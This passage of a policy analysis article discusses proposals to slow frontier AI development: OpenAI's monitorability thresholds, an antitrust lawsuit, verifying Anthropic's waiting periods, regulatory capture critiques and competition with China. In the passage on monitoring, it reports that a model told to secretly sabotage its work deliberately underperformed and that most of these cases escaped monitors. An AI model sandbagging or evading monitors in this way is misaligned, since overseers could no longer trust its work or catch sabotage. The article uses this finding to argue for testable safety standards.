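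On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman included Pachocki's limits in a broader proposal. They want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They also want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they want the test to be whether people can still monitor the models.

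Altman and Brockman's reason is that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor" as they have become more capable. They give no figures, but OpenAI had already found monitoring less reliable with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, though one is plausible because a model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down gives a monitor less to read.

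This is the most promising part of OpenAI's proposal because it ties progress to a safeguard that researchers can test. A standard might require monitors to catch 95% of the cases in which a model told to secretly sabotage its work does so. Astra would apparently have failed such a test, since OpenAI's monitors missed most of the cases in which it did badly on purpose. Pachocki suggests the milestone might be a successor to the present monitors of written reasoning. However, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

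The limit relative to people is much vaguer. Perplexity can't be used to compare models with people, because skill at guessing the next token in OpenAI's codebase isn't a sensible measure of human intelligence. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

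Amodei foresaw that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could hinder his September proposal, so he asked the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers.

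The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to slow down reduces what subscribers get for their money. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, but say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The executives had publicly agreed on a general direction, but not on a speed. If all four companies signed a contract to wait 90 days between models, the plaintiffs would have a much clearer agreement to challenge. This is a problem because a slowdown works best when the rule is precise and the companies can check each other's compliance. A law avoids this problem, since a company that waits because Congress requires it has not made a deal with its rivals.

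Altman said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", but on 29 September he and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

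The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't penalize companies for racing. It could still help if the companies mainly need reassurance about one another. According to Altman, the signatories agreed to establish shared standards and best practices, and he wants perplexity to be part of that discussion.

Any body that sets these standards will need tests, thresholds and qualified assessors. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's earlier proposal for regulation described these in much less detail than it described the pre-emption of state laws. According to the paper, most of what would make the system work had "yet to be built", and policymakers would have to build much of it.

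### Can anyone check that Anthropic slowed down?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date for pretraining and will not see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule.

The same article reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its S-1 of 26 October. The delay is likely real, because a company can face legal consequences for a false statement to investors. The 14-day rule is harder to check, but an embedded evaluator with access to the company's usage records could see whether researchers were using a new model too early. The objection is therefore a better argument for giving evaluators the access that Amodei promised than against waiting periods.

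### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Some critics think the leading companies are asking for rules that would protect them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating laboratories that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. Leo Fan, the founder of another technology company, made a similar point about Anthropic's call in June for the option to slow down. He told the Miami Herald that a pause only a few laboratories could carry out starts to look like a "competitive moat".

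The waiting period would do little to protect leading companies from competition, because it would apply to models that advance the frontier. A company six months behind could keep working at full speed and catch up. Mandatory tests, audits and evaluators are more likely to discourage newcomers, because a small company would find them harder to afford. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only above a high level of capability and keeping developers off the bodies that write the tests.

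Anthropic's restraint has also given its rivals an opportunity. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Slowing down would therefore have been a poor way for Anthropic to seek an advantage.

### Too weak for the danger, or too slow for the race

Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to build superintelligence, thinks the proposals are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour is no substitute for stopping the car.

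He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days, as in Anthropic's experiment, would then add 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks is needed. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in Amodei's proposal to Congress, would add 12 to 18 months, which roughly matches his estimate.

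Amodei could reply that one company can't be expected to bear the full burden of a rule meant for all of them. The payoff table supports this reply, and he calls the 14 days only a first small step. But his own forecast weakens the reply. In September, he thought a dangerous swarm might be 6 to 12 months away, so it could arrive before Congress passes anything.

Zvi asks why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and how he would find out if he was wrong. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't answer either question. Zvi also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. He might still say no, because his stated objections to a pause include the benefits of AI as well as the danger that authoritarian states will build it first.

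China is the main obstacle to a longer wait. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers worked at the same speed but didn't wait, a 90-day rule would shorten the American lead by up to 90 days with each generation. A six-month lead could be gone after two generations and a one-year lead after four, before the six waits in Häggström's example ended.

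Amodei wants to slow China by other means. He supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Zvi considers the American lead more secure than Amodei does. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might slow down too if those models arrived more slowly.

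But these measures make a shared limit harder to negotiate. Amodei is asking China to cooperate on safety while he tries to widen the American lead, and the state newspaper China Daily has complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". A 14-day wait is short enough for American companies to adopt without China, but gaining the year or two that Amodei wants would probably require either Chinese participation or export controls that work much better than anyone can now guarantee.
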